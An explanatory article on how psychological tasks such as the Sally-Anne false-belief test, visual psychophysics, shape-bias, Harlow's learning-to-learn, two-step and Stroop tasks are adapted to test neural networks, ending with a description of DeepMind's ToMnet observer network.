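# Using Cognitive-Science Tasks to Test Neural Networks, with Theory of Mind as the Main Case

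## Psychological tasks and what a pass can show

Psychologists cannot observe minds directly, so they give a person, an infant or an animal a task, record what the subject does, and infer which abilities could have produced that behaviour. Researchers now give similar tasks to artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The tasks test abilities such as attention, learning to learn, and theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to predict behaviour from them. Researchers have used the widest range of tests for theory of mind, first on apes and children and later on networks.

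One score on one task is weak evidence of an ability, because there is nearly always another way to get the answers right. Experimenters therefore build at least two versions of a task that differ in only one feature, which should affect a subject's answers only if the subject has the ability. They infer the ability from how the answers differ between versions.

### From Sarah to Sally and Anne

The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to anyone. Their subject, Sarah, was a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. She watched four short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get at bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling, in another they lay outside the bars, and in a third they lay outside the bars with a box in the way. In the last tape,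 heavy cement blocks sat on the box. The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah saw a man who wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also took simpler explanations seriously. She might have matched the objects in the photograph to those on the screen. To guard against this, they had put every object into every tape. She might also have completed a sequence she knew from her own life. Or she might have imagined herself in the cage and picked what she would do there, which they called empathy.

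To test for empathy, they filmed the same four problems again with a different actor. The first actor was Keith, Sarah's favourite trainer, and the second was "Bill", an acquaintance for whom she showed no affection. Sarah now chose between a photograph of a good outcome and one of a bad outcome, such as the actor falling over the box. She picked the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith and two out of eight for Bill. The difference between the scores matters because a chimpanzee who was choosing what she herself would do should have treated the two men alike.

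The result suggested that Sarah cared who the actor was, and perhaps that she was picking what she would like to see happen to him. But it still did not show that she had any view about what he knew, which was what Premack and Woodruff wanted to find out. They also tried a test aimed at knowledge, with a small child and an adult as the actors, and Sarah chose the correct act five times out of six for each. They judged that outcome indeterminate, partly because a real child of that age could have done all the tasks.

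In a philosopher's reply to the paper, *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) asked why Sarah could not have predicted the man's behaviour from his past behaviour and his surroundings, without thinking about his mind. He proposed letting Sarah see someone turn the key while the man was not looking, then testing whether her prediction took account of what he had missed. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace the same reasoning to Daniel Dennett and other commentators. An observer who knows that the chocolate is in the basket can predict that someone looking for food will search there, and needs to think about that person's belief only when it is wrong.

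A false-belief task tests whether the subject predicts that someone will act on a belief the subject knows to be wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first version for children in 1983. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child has to point to where the character will look on returning. According to their abstract, as reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

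Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted the procedure for autistic children, with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome for comparison. Their simpler version, the Sally-Anne task, became the standard one. In the form that Bloom and German describe, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. Anne then moves it to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look. Four-year-olds tend to give the right answer, the basket, while younger children tend to name the box, where the chocolate is.

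### What the extra questions are for

The experimenter also asks where the chocolate is now (the reality question) and where it was at the beginning (the memory question). A child who was not paying attention when Anne moved the chocolate thinks it is still in the basket, and so gives the correct answer, "the basket", for the wrong reason. The reality question catches this false pass. The memory question catches false failures, in which a child understands that Sally is mistaken but has forgotten where the chocolate started, and so can answer correctly only by luck. Wimmer and Perner used a check of this sort to show that forgetting was not the main cause of errors. Among the four- to six-year-olds who made an error, only about 20% had failed to remember the first location.

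Neither question rules out that a subject knows both locations and names the first one out of habit. Such a habit is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Naming the original location is correct on every standard false-belief item. To detect this shortcut, the experimenter needs a true-belief control, a matched item in which the character sees the change, so the correct answer is the new location. For example, if Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the chocolate to the box, she should look in the box.

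Psychologists first used true-belief items to check that three-year-olds could follow the story, which they could. Several laboratories have found that, surprisingly, children begin to fail these items at about age four, just when they begin to pass false-belief tasks, and recover only at about eight to ten.

One explanation is that these children use a shortcut of their own. On this account, a four-year-old assumes that people who can see what is going on get things right and people who can't see it get things wrong. This rule gives the right answer for Sally but fails in a true-belief story where the character watches the move, steps out and comes back. She cannot see inside the box when she returns, so the child concludes that she will get it wrong. The other explanation is that the children understand belief well enough but the question confuses them. Everybody has just watched the object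 move, so the answer is obvious and a child may well suspect a trick.

The two explanations disagree about whether children who fail lack the ability (competence) or have it but don't show it under the demands of a particular test (performance). Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. They varied two things independently. In half of the conditions, the story had the features that ought to trigger the shortcut: a cat watches a flower go from one box to another, leaves and returns, and nobody reminds the child of what the cat saw. In half of the conditions, they also added a cow who had missed the move, which gave more point to asking what each animal would do.

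Among the 117 children who had already passed an ordinary false-belief task, those who got the triggering story and the silly question were right on only 20% of true-belief trials. Changing either factor brought the children above chance. The most important condition combined the triggering story with the cow. A child who relies on the seeing rule cannot get both animals right there, because the rule gives the wrong box for both, and neither can a child who relies on where the flower really is. The children answered both questions correctly more often than they would have by guessing.

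That is good evidence that these children have more than the shortcut, though the argument continues. William Fabricius, the leading advocate of the shortcut account, reanalysed the data in 2026 and found that the four-and-a-half-year-olds were at chance in this condition. In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) reply that his figure includes children who had failed the first false-belief task, and that among those who had passed it, every age group got at least 75% right. They concede that their analysis of the crucial condition was exploratory. They also leave room for a milder view, that children understand belief but sometimes fall back on the seeing rule.

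Even with children, after four decades, a pass on the standard task did not settle which process produced it. Settling that took a crossed design and a condition in which the rival explanations predicted different answers.

### Three kinds of network

The networks that researchers put through such tasks differ a good deal in what they can take in and what they can do.

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error. The network picks actions in a simulated world, and training strengthens the choices that lead to reward. An experimenter can put such an agent in a maze and watch where it goes, as with a rat. Designers often give the agent partial observability, meaning that it sees only part of the state of its world, such as the area of the maze around it. This matters for theory of mind because it makes false beliefs possible, as when Sally holds a false belief because the move happened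 outside her view.

Meta-learned networks are trained on many related problems so that they learn to adapt quickly to a new one. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) used a language model to write tasks resembling everyday problems, trained a second network on those tasks, and compared that network with human volunteers. The second network predicted people's choices, trial by trial, better than a range of established cognitive models did. This result shows that the network resembles people, which is slightly different from showing that it has an ability. ToMnet, a 2018 network that observes other agents and predicts their moves, is also meta-learned.

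Giving psychological tests to language models was called machine psychology by 2023, when *Machine Psychology* (2023) used the name as its title. In *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, Yax and Palminteri (2026) make a practical case for these tests. They point out that the models are too large to understand by inspection and that developers rarely disclose their training methods, and they argue that psychology already has methods for studying subjects whose inner workings are out of reach.

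They also warn that a language model has its own way of perceiving and acting, which limits the tasks it makes sense to give it. They call this its "umwelt", the biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. In the Sally-Anne task, for example, a child watches puppets and has to work out that Sally, who was outside, could not have seen the object being moved. When the show is turned into a paragraph, the text may state outright that Sally did not see this, which removes part of the problem the child had to solve. The memory question also changes its meaning, because the model still has the whole story in front of it when it answers. And unlike a four-year-old, the model has very probably read about Sally and Anne, and may repeat the published answer. Yax and Palminteri list this contamination among the problems a test designer has to deal with, along with the randomness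 of a model's answers and their sensitivity to wording.

*mini-psych-agent* (2026) describes a small program that runs a language model through psychological tasks adapted to text and controls what the model remembers. The model receives instructions and observations in words and replies with actions. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, and its memory is wiped between runs. The researchers compare five memory arrangements within a run, ranging from no record of earlier steps to a complete record, with selective summaries in between. Experimenters testing a child need a control question to measure memory, but here they set it themselves, so a low score under one arrangement may reflect that arrangement rather than the model's ability.

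### Weighing a pass

The reasoning behind all these controls has a simple mathematical form. Take two hypotheses about a subject: that it has the ability, and that it uses some particular shortcut. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed results if the first hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if the second is true. Bayes' rule then gives

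odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a capable subject passes any one item with probability 0.95, since even capable subjects sometimes slip, while a rival using the shortcut "name the original location" always passes false-belief items. The capable subject would pass twenty false-belief items in a row with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, and the rival would do so with probability 1. A perfect score therefore favours the shortcut by about 2.8 to 1, and further passes on items of the same kind would favour it even more.

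If we add one true-belief control, the capable subject again passes with probability 0.95. The subject with the shortcut usually names the wrong place and passes only by accident, say with probability 0.05. A pass on this item therefore favours the ability by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. That outweighs the twenty false-belief items together and leaves the combined evidence at about 6.8 to 1 for the ability. Passing a second control raises this to about 129 to 1.

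How much this should change someone's view depends on what they believed before the test. Someone who thought the shortcut was ten times more likely than the ability, perhaps because the subject is a language model trained on the textbooks, would still lean slightly towards the shortcut after one control. After two, they would favour the ability by about 13 to 1. Yax and Palminteri describe their method in Bayesian terms like these. The model's umwelt, meaning what it can perceive and do, affects how plausible each hypothesis was before the test.

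The same scheme applies to failures, but here performance problems matter again. Suppose a subject with no grasp of belief says where the chocolate really is, and so fails a false-belief item with probability 0.95. If capable subjects fail only 5% of the time, one failure counts 19 to 1 against the ability. But if 40% of capable subjects misunderstand the wording and fail for that reason alone, their overall failure rate rises to 43%, and a failure counts only about 2.2 to 1 against the ability. A pass still counts more than 11 to 1 in its favour. Bloom and German described this asymmetry without calculating it. The child has to follow two characters, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. They argued that a child may fail for any of these reasons, so failure need not be informative, whereas success is.

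We should be more careful about interpreting a pass on a false-belief task when the subject is a network. A young child's success is informative because the obvious alternative strategy, answering with the object's real location, fails the task. A network trained on many stories about moved objects might pass by reproducing patterns from those stories.

A likelihood ratio compares the ability with one named alternative, but the model may have passed in some other way. Consider the rule "name the original location if the story has the character leave before the move, and otherwise name the final one". It passes both the false-belief items and the simple controls, so a new kind of item is needed to distinguish it from the ability. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes this argument in general form. Decades of research on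 people have narrowed down the strategies a subject might plausibly be using, and psychologists know roughly how attention, motivation and limited memory affect a score. Much less is known about either in language models, so the same behaviour fits many hypotheses. The paper concludes that evidence from inside the network can separate these hypotheses where behaviour cannot. Yax and Palminteri are more hopeful about behaviour. The disagreement is partly about how inventive the experimenter is, since each well-chosen control rules out another alternative, but nobody has a list of all the alternatives.

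Finally, the multiplication is valid only if the items are independent, and often they are not. A researcher can easily produce a hundred test items by writing one story and swapping the names, objects and containers. Suppose the shortcut has a 0.05 chance of passing a control because one template in twenty contains an accidental cue, such as a last sentence that mentions the box, which always leads a subject without the ability to the right answer. Suppose too that a capable subject passes every item made from nineteen templates in twenty and fails every item made from the other one. Then the probability of passing ten controls from a single template is 0.95 for the capable subject and 0.05 for the subject using the shortcut. The ratio is 19 to 1, the same as for a single item. Treating the ten items as independent would have given 19 to the tenth power, or about six trillion to one.

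Real sets of items lie between these extremes, and how much to discount them is usually a guess. But ten separately written stories with two items each give more evidence than one story with two hundred items.

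## Attention, word-learning and reward tasks given to trained networks

Researchers have also used matched conditions to test networks on vision, word learning, learning from reward and the control of attention. It is easier to see how the method works in these areas than in theory of mind, because the human results are old and many laboratories have repeated them.

### A psychology laboratory inside a game

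Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on physical properties such as size and contrast. The experimenter varies one property to find the threshold at which the subject can still do a simple task, as an optician does with a letter chart. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built *Psychlab*, a laboratory for such measurements inside DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D game world in which DeepMind trained reinforcement-learning agents. The agent stands in front of a large simulated monitor and answers by turning its view towards something on the screen. A person can do the same trials with a mouse.

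The researchers studied UNREAL, an agent that combines a memory with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. UNREAL could not follow spoken instructions, so the researchers taught it each task as one would teach a monkey, by rewarding every correct trial. The program raised the difficulty when the subject got at least 75% of a sample of harder trials right, and lowered it when the subject got fewer than half right.

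Leibo and colleagues measured visual acuity by showing a ring with a gap in it at smaller and smaller sizes and asking where the gap was. The agent UNREAL, which sees the world at a resolution of 84 × 84 pixels, did worse even than a person whose screen had the same resolution. The human data came from a single expert observer, who was also one of the paper's authors. One person is too few to establish what is normal for humans, but one person doing better is enough to show that the pixels contain information the agent is not using. The researchers suspect that the network loses fine detail when it shrinks the image between its layers.

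In the search task, people find a target that differs from the other items in one feature, such as colour, in about the same time however many items are on the screen. When only a combination of features identifies the target, such as a magenta T among magenta letters and Ts of other colours, each extra item adds to the time. The human observer showed both patterns. UNREAL found the target almost every time, but its response time did not depend on the number of items, even for combinations.

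The agent and humans have similar accuracy scores, but their response times show that they search differently, as expected of a network that processes the whole image at once. It would be odd to count this against the agent, since it only lacks a human limitation. The agent's time is counted in game steps, so its speed can't be compared directly with that of humans, but the shapes of the response-time curves can.

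The acuity result led Leibo and colleagues to change the agent. They also found that UNREAL learned to point at a large letter faster than at a small one. They then offered it two objects, one worth two points and the other worth one. It tended to settle on the more valuable object when the two were the same size, but on the less valuable one when that one was larger. Their explanation is that training a convolutional network adds up the corrections from every position in the image, so a large object produces larger corrections.

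If so, magnifying whatever the agent is looking at should help. The researchers rendered the scene at 168 × 168 pixels and sampled 84 × 84 pixels from it, densely in the centre and sparsely towards the edges, to crudely imitate the fovea of the human eye. The agent improved on all eight levels of laser tag, which were existing games that they had not designed for this purpose.

This is a good example of using a psychological test to find a repair, although the improvement does not prove the explanation. The new input made central objects larger and showed them in finer detail, and an agent with poor acuity might have benefited from the detail alone. Magnifying the centre of the old 84 × 84 image would test the effect of size without the added detail.

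UNREAL also performed at chance on three tasks that require combining information over time: judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting, noticing a change in an array after a delay, and tracking several moving objects. Its training may partly explain this, since macaques learn the dot task through a series of easier steps, whereas UNREAL started with the full version.

### Which objects share a name

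A child who hears a new word has to guess what else the word covers. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbits, animals, white things or that particular rabbit. Children narrow the possibilities partly through a shape bias, a tendency to extend a new name to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size.

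Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a version of the children's test to Inception, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. Each item has three pictures, such as a silver tuning fork (the probe), a silver guitar capo (the colour match) and a black tuning fork (the shape match). Each match has a new name, and the probe gets the name of the match that is closer to it in the network's internal representation. The shape bias is the proportion of probes that get the shape match's name, so 0.5 means no preference.

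Inception scored 0.68 on photographs of objects that psychologists had used with children, and 0.97 on pictures that one of the researchers collected from the web. The higher score is weaker evidence because objects in the web pictures could match in more than outline. A black tuning fork and a silver one, for example, are the same kind of object with the same parts. The first set is the better test of shape because it controlled for object size and background.

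Ritter and colleagues then trained fifteen copies of Inception that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting values. All fifteen reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. Their shape bias averaged 0.63 on the psychologists' pictures (standard deviation 0.05) and 0.96 on the web pictures (standard deviation 0.04). Shape bias had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.15 and −0.06, respectively). They concluded that networks with the same design and the same accuracy can arrive at qualitatively different solutions.

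The small number of test items makes this conclusion shakier than it sounds. Suppose all fifteen networks had exactly the same leaning towards shape, and chance settled each choice separately. On fifty items with an average of 0.63, their scores would still vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

which is more than the 0.05 observed. The same calculation for the thirty web items gives 0.04, about what the researchers found. And the fifty items were really ten sets of objects, each photographed on five backgrounds, so chance could produce an even wider spread. The networks certainly made different choices on these pictures. To show that some of them rely on shape more than others do in general, one would need more objects, or evidence that the networks with high scores on one set of pictures also have high scores on the other.

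The average preference for shape over colour is better supported, and it also appeared in a second network trained on Inception's output. This network, designed to learn names from single examples, scored 0.70 and 1.0 for shape preference on the two sets.

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested shape against texture, using pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while the ImageNet-trained networks of the time mostly classified the pictures by texture. So a network can prefer shape to colour and still depend mainly on texture, which is not how children extend words. The preference for texture depends on the training and the model. Geirhos and colleagues shifted networks towards shape by training them on images with altered textures, and in 2023 Google researchers reported that a vision model with 22 billion parameters classified images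 by shape most of the time.

### Learning with fixed weights

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published a study in which monkeys learned how to learn by solving a long series of small problems. Each problem had two new objects, one of which always covered some food. The objects changed sides at random. On the first trial of each problem the monkey could only guess, but after a lot of practice it chose the right object on every later trial.

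In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave the task to recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves at each step and so can carry information forward in time. The network received a view of a simulated screen with two photographs on it and chose one by turning towards it. It also received its last action and last reward as inputs. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) over a long series of these problems. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new photographs.

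From the second trial onwards, a successful network always chose the rewarded photograph, whichever one it had tried first. Since its weights could not change, it must have held what it learned about the new pair in its activity. Success depended on the seed, and even with the better of two designs, only 43% of training runs reached this level. The result shows meta-learning but not much insight into the task, because a network only needs to choose the same photograph again if it was rewarded and switch to the other if it wasn't.

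Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) used these networks to develop a theory of the brain in which the chemical signal dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex to become a fast learning system of its own. People choosing between two uncertain options give more weight to recent outcomes when the chances of reward are changing quickly. In one of their experiments, the network did the same with its weights fixed. Its effective learning rate, meaning how far one outcome shifted its choices, was orders of magnitude larger than the learning rate of 0.00005 used to adjust its weights during training.

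The two-step task can help show what kind of learning takes place in that activity. Psychologists designed it to distinguish two ways of choosing. A model-free learner repeats actions that led to reward, while a model-based learner plans using its knowledge of where its actions usually lead.

In the 2016 version, each trial begins with a choice between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state X 75% of the time and to state Y 25% of the time, and B does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The state with the higher reward probability changes at random from one episode to the next, but the transition probabilities stay the same.

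The informative trials are those on which the subject reaches a state by the rare route. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in Y by the rare route and gets a reward. A model-free learner credits A and repeats it. A model-based learner infers that Y is good and switches to B, which usually leads there. If Y is the good state, A leads to a reward with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, and B with probability 0.7. The predictions for a subject that has just chosen A are as follows.

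| What happened after A | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route to X, reward | A again | A again |
| Usual route to X, no reward | Switch to B | Switch to B |
| Rare route to Y, reward | A again | Switch to B |
| Rare route to Y, no reward | Switch to B | A again |

Real subjects only tend to follow these patterns, so the experimenter measures how often a subject repeats its first choice after each kind of trial. The subject looks model-free if only reward affects this rate, and model-based if the effect of reward reverses after a rare route.

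Wang and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm, yet it produced the model-based pattern. This was possible because the routes never changed during training, so the slow adjustment of the weights had time to build in the best response to every kind of outcome. At test, the only unknown was whether X or Y was currently the good state.

It can do that without planning. If the odds that Y is the good state start out even, one reward in Y raises the probability to 0.9, because a reward there is nine times as likely when Y is good as when it is bad. A second reward in Y raises it to about 0.99. A network can carry this running estimate in its activity and follow a rule, stored in its weights, of choosing B when Y is probably good and A when X is. This is called a latent-state strategy because it tracks a hidden fact about the situation. It gives the same four answers as the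 model-based column of the table, but it doesn't require working out where A and B lead. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their result was open to other interpretations of this kind.

Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, compared the two explanations. They trained recurrent networks on a task of this type and fitted several families of models to the networks' choices. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state models gave trial-by-trial choice probabilities that matched the networks'. The networks' activity patterns clustered by second state and reward, and further training brought them closer to the latent-state pattern.

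The standard analysis therefore supports the conclusion that the network's choices take the structure of the task into account, but not that the network looks ahead. To test for that, researchers could change the routes so that A now usually leads to Y, and let the subject observe the new routes without any rewards. A planner could use this information in its next choice, while a subject with the stored rule would keep choosing B to reach Y.

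Some biological evidence supports the broader idea that slow learning happens in a network's connections and fast learning in its activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, in which learning across sessions relied on changes to connections and learning within a session relied on recurrent activity. This is evidence about where the two kinds of learning happen, but it doesn't show which strategy the fast kind uses.

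### Language models and the Stroop test

In the Stroop test, a person has to name the ink colour of printed colour words. People tend to answer more slowly when the word "red" appears in blue, because they have to suppress the automatic response of reading it. Psychologists use the test to measure executive control, the part of attention that keeps behaviour on the instructed task when another response comes more easily. Language models also have a component called "attention", but it calculates how much weight each part of the input gets.

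The June 2026 reports that language models fail this test come from a PNAS Nexus paper, *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, by Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan. (The transformer is the design behind today's language models.) The main experiments used two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dolan (2026) reports in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* that each model received an image containing between one and forty words and was told to read the words or name their colours. Some lists had ink colours that matched the words, some had colours that didn't, and some had a mixture. The experiments also used neutral office-related words and strings of the letter X.

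GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly when given five colour words printed in mismatched colours. According to the journal's press release, PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, its accuracy fell to 57% with ten words and 15% with forty, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's held up until twenty words and then dropped to 24% at forty. Both models' accuracy was close to zero on mismatched words in mixed lists. Word reading stayed nearly perfect throughout, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. People maintain about 95% accuracy in colour naming even in very long tests.

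TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that in a smaller test of newer models in September 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did only slightly better than their predecessors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar trouble. All five models have since been superseded, and the study does not provide direct evidence about their successors.

The evidence points to a conflict between reading and colour naming, rather than trouble seeing small coloured print or keeping place in a list of forty. High accuracy with matching inks doesn't rule out these visual problems, because a model that only reads the words will also get the colours right. The strings of Xs are a much better control. The models had to locate them and name their colours in the same way, but had nothing to read, and they were almost perfect. If any readable word were enough to disrupt colour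 naming, "desk" should cause as many errors as "red", yet both models did better on neutral words than on mismatched ones. When they failed, they tended to give the word itself.

It is less clear why longer lists should make the conflict worse. A language model writes its answers one after another, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next. Once it has read a word or two instead of naming the colour, it may continue that pattern. GPT-4o's scores fit this explanation rather well. Converted from percentages, they are about 4.6 correct colours out of five, 5.7 out of ten, 4.4 out of twenty and 6 out of forty, as though it named five or so colours and then began to read. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores fit less well, because it got about fifteen colours right in lists of twenty and only about ten in lists of forty. Asking for the colour of one word at a time from the same image would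 test the explanation, because the model would have no earlier answers to continue.

A text-only Stroop test also produces strong interference. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of cognitive tasks for people and language models, found that models' accuracy fell from 93% on matching trials to 56% on mismatched ones, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. Models answered with the word 38% of the time, and people did so 4% of the time. The effect was much smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, and only four of them showed it.

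That counts against the strongest claim in the PNAS Nexus paper, that the transformer design limits how well models can resolve such conflicts. Larger models generally share the design, so they should share the limitation. The claim may still hold for long lists, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did well when the list was short. Patel himself told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists reliably, though he regards this as skill at one task, not general control.

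Input format is a more serious worry in the flanker task, another test of attention, in which the subject responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the letters around it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found near-perfect accuracy when all the letters called for the same response, and about 40–60% when the outer letters called for the other one, which is roughly what guessing between two responses would give. A subject unable to ignore the outer letters would answer wrongly nearly every time. Language models take in text in chunks that often contain several letters, so some of them may have had trouble finding the middle one. A simple control would be to ask only which letter is in the middle. The published version, de Langis (2026), concludes that models may have deficits in attentional control, for which reasoning models often do not fully compensate.

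There is also some disagreement about what should count as passing. GPT-5 did the Stroop test flawlessly when it wrote and ran a program to name the colours. Patel considers this cheating, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. This is a fair objection if the test is meant to measure how well the network suppresses a habitual response, since the program removes the need to suppress it. But if the aim is to find out whether the whole system can follow an instruction despite a distraction, using a tool that avoids the distraction is a good way to do it.

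## A network trained to predict other agents

ToMnet ("Theory of Mind neural network") watches other artificial agents move around a maze and predicts what they will do, whereas the networks in the experiments so far did the tasks themselves. This observer network takes no actions in the maze, receives no reward there and cannot affect the agents it watches. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain built ToMnet and gave it a version of the Sally-Anne task.

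Researchers had already written programs that infer an agent's goals or beliefs from its actions. Those programs usually start from an assumption supplied by the programmer, such as that agents pursue their goals efficiently apart from random mistakes. They then work backwards from the actions to the goals that would explain them. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted a network to learn how agents behave. Learning this is an advantage when the agents are themselves trained networks, because nobody can write down their behavior in advance.

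### The prediction problem

Every maze is an 11 × 11 grid with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. It consumes an object by stepping on it, which ends the episode.

Reinforcement-learning researchers normally treat the reward as part of the environment. Rabinowitz and colleagues made it part of the agent instead, and did the same with eyesight. They define agent number i as

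A_i = (Ω_i, ω_i, R_i, γ_i, π_i),

where Ω_i is the set of observations the agent can have, ω_i determines what it observes in each state of the maze, R_i is its reward function, and γ_i is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The last item, π_i, is the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action. Two agents in the same maze can therefore have different goals and see different amounts of it.

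Training consists of many encounters. In each one, ToMnet receives records of a single agent's past episodes in other mazes, followed by a new maze, sometimes with the agent's first moves in it. It then predicts what the agent does next. The training algorithm compares the prediction with what the agent did and adjusts ToMnet's weights. ToMnet's input includes the whole maze and every action, but no information about the agent's goal, policy, identity or range of vision.

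The next encounter usually involves a different agent, so the network has to learn how to characterise an unfamiliar agent from a few episodes. This makes the problem one of meta-learning. The weights stay fixed during testing, as they did in the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on Harlow's monkey task.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call the network's weights a "general theory of mind" and its summary of one agent an "agent-specific theory of mind". They compare these to a Bayesian reasoner's prior and posterior, its predictions before and after seeing the agent behave. The comparison is helpful, but the names should not count as evidence that the network represents anything like a belief or a desire. Any network trained this way would have such weights and summaries, whether or not it did.

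### The three modules

The first module, the character net, reads the past episodes. Write τ_ij for the record of agent i's states and actions in past episode j. A learned network f, with weights θ, turns each record into a list of numbers, and the module adds the lists together:

e_char,i = Σ_j f_θ(τ_ij), for j = 1 to N_past.

The agent embedding is the vector in which an observer network summarises what it has learned about one agent. It is a sum over episodes, so their order makes no difference and the same module works for any number of them. If there are no episodes, the embedding is zero. The sum can also grow as episodes accumulate, so its size can indicate how much evidence there is. *ToMCAT* (2025), a later design for teams of agents, averages over the episodes instead.

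The mental state net reads the current episode, k, up to the step before the prediction:

e_mental,i = g_φ(τ_ik from step 0 to step t − 1, e_char,i).

Here g is a second learned network, with weights φ. Finally, the prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state of the maze, x_t, and gives a probability for every possible action a:

π̂(a | x_t, e_char,i, e_mental,i).

In the experiments with trained agents, the character embedding had eight numbers, while the mental state embedding had 32 for each of the 121 squares, enough to hold a detailed map of the maze and the agent's route through it. The researchers named the mental state module for the job they hoped it would do, but nothing in the design requires it to store what the agent believes.

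In most experiments the prediction net also estimates which objects the agent will consume by the end of the episode and which squares it will visit. The second of these is called the successor representation. For a square s it is

SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) × Σ_k γ^k × [1 if the agent is on s at step t + k, otherwise 0],

where k runs from 0 to the end of the episode and Z makes the values for all squares add up to 1. The discount γ determines how far ahead the prediction reaches. ToMnet made this prediction for three discounts, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Before the division by Z, a visit ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.001 with the first, 0.35 with the second and 0.90 with the third.

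The penalty, or loss, for an action prediction is −log π̂(a_t), where π̂(a_t) is the probability the network gave to a_t, the action the agent took. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 1.61 if it was 0.2, the same as guessing evenly among five actions. The errors in all the predictions are used to train all three modules together. The character net gets no separate training signal about an agent's character, so it learns to keep whatever information helps the predictions.

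### Random agents

The first experiment used agents with no goals. Each agent ignored its surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. To create a species, Rabinowitz and colleagues drew each agent's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how evenly an agent spreads its choices. Almost every agent repeats one action nearly all the time when α is 0.01, while agents mix their actions much more when α is 3.

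This case is simple enough to calculate the Bayes-optimal prediction, the best one available to an observer who knows how the agents came about. Rabinowitz and colleagues write Dir(α) with a single number, which by the usual convention is the value shared by all five actions. Bayes' rule then works as though the observer had already seen each action α times. If the agent has since performed one action n times and no others, the probability that it will perform that action again is

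(α + n) / (5α + n).

| Past observations, all of the same action | α = 0.01 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Some authors instead use α for the total over all actions. The entries for one and five observations at α = 3 would then be 0.40 and 0.70, but the contrast between the columns would remain. A single step to the left is almost conclusive evidence of how an agent from the first species behaves, but only weak evidence for an agent from the second.

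For each species, the researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 sampled agents. They left out the mental state net, and for this experiment the character net combined past episodes with a recurrent network instead of a sum. ToMnet's predictions were close to Bayes-optimal. Each network also predicted the behavior of new agents from its own species better than that of agents from another, as expected if it had learned a prior suited to its training data.

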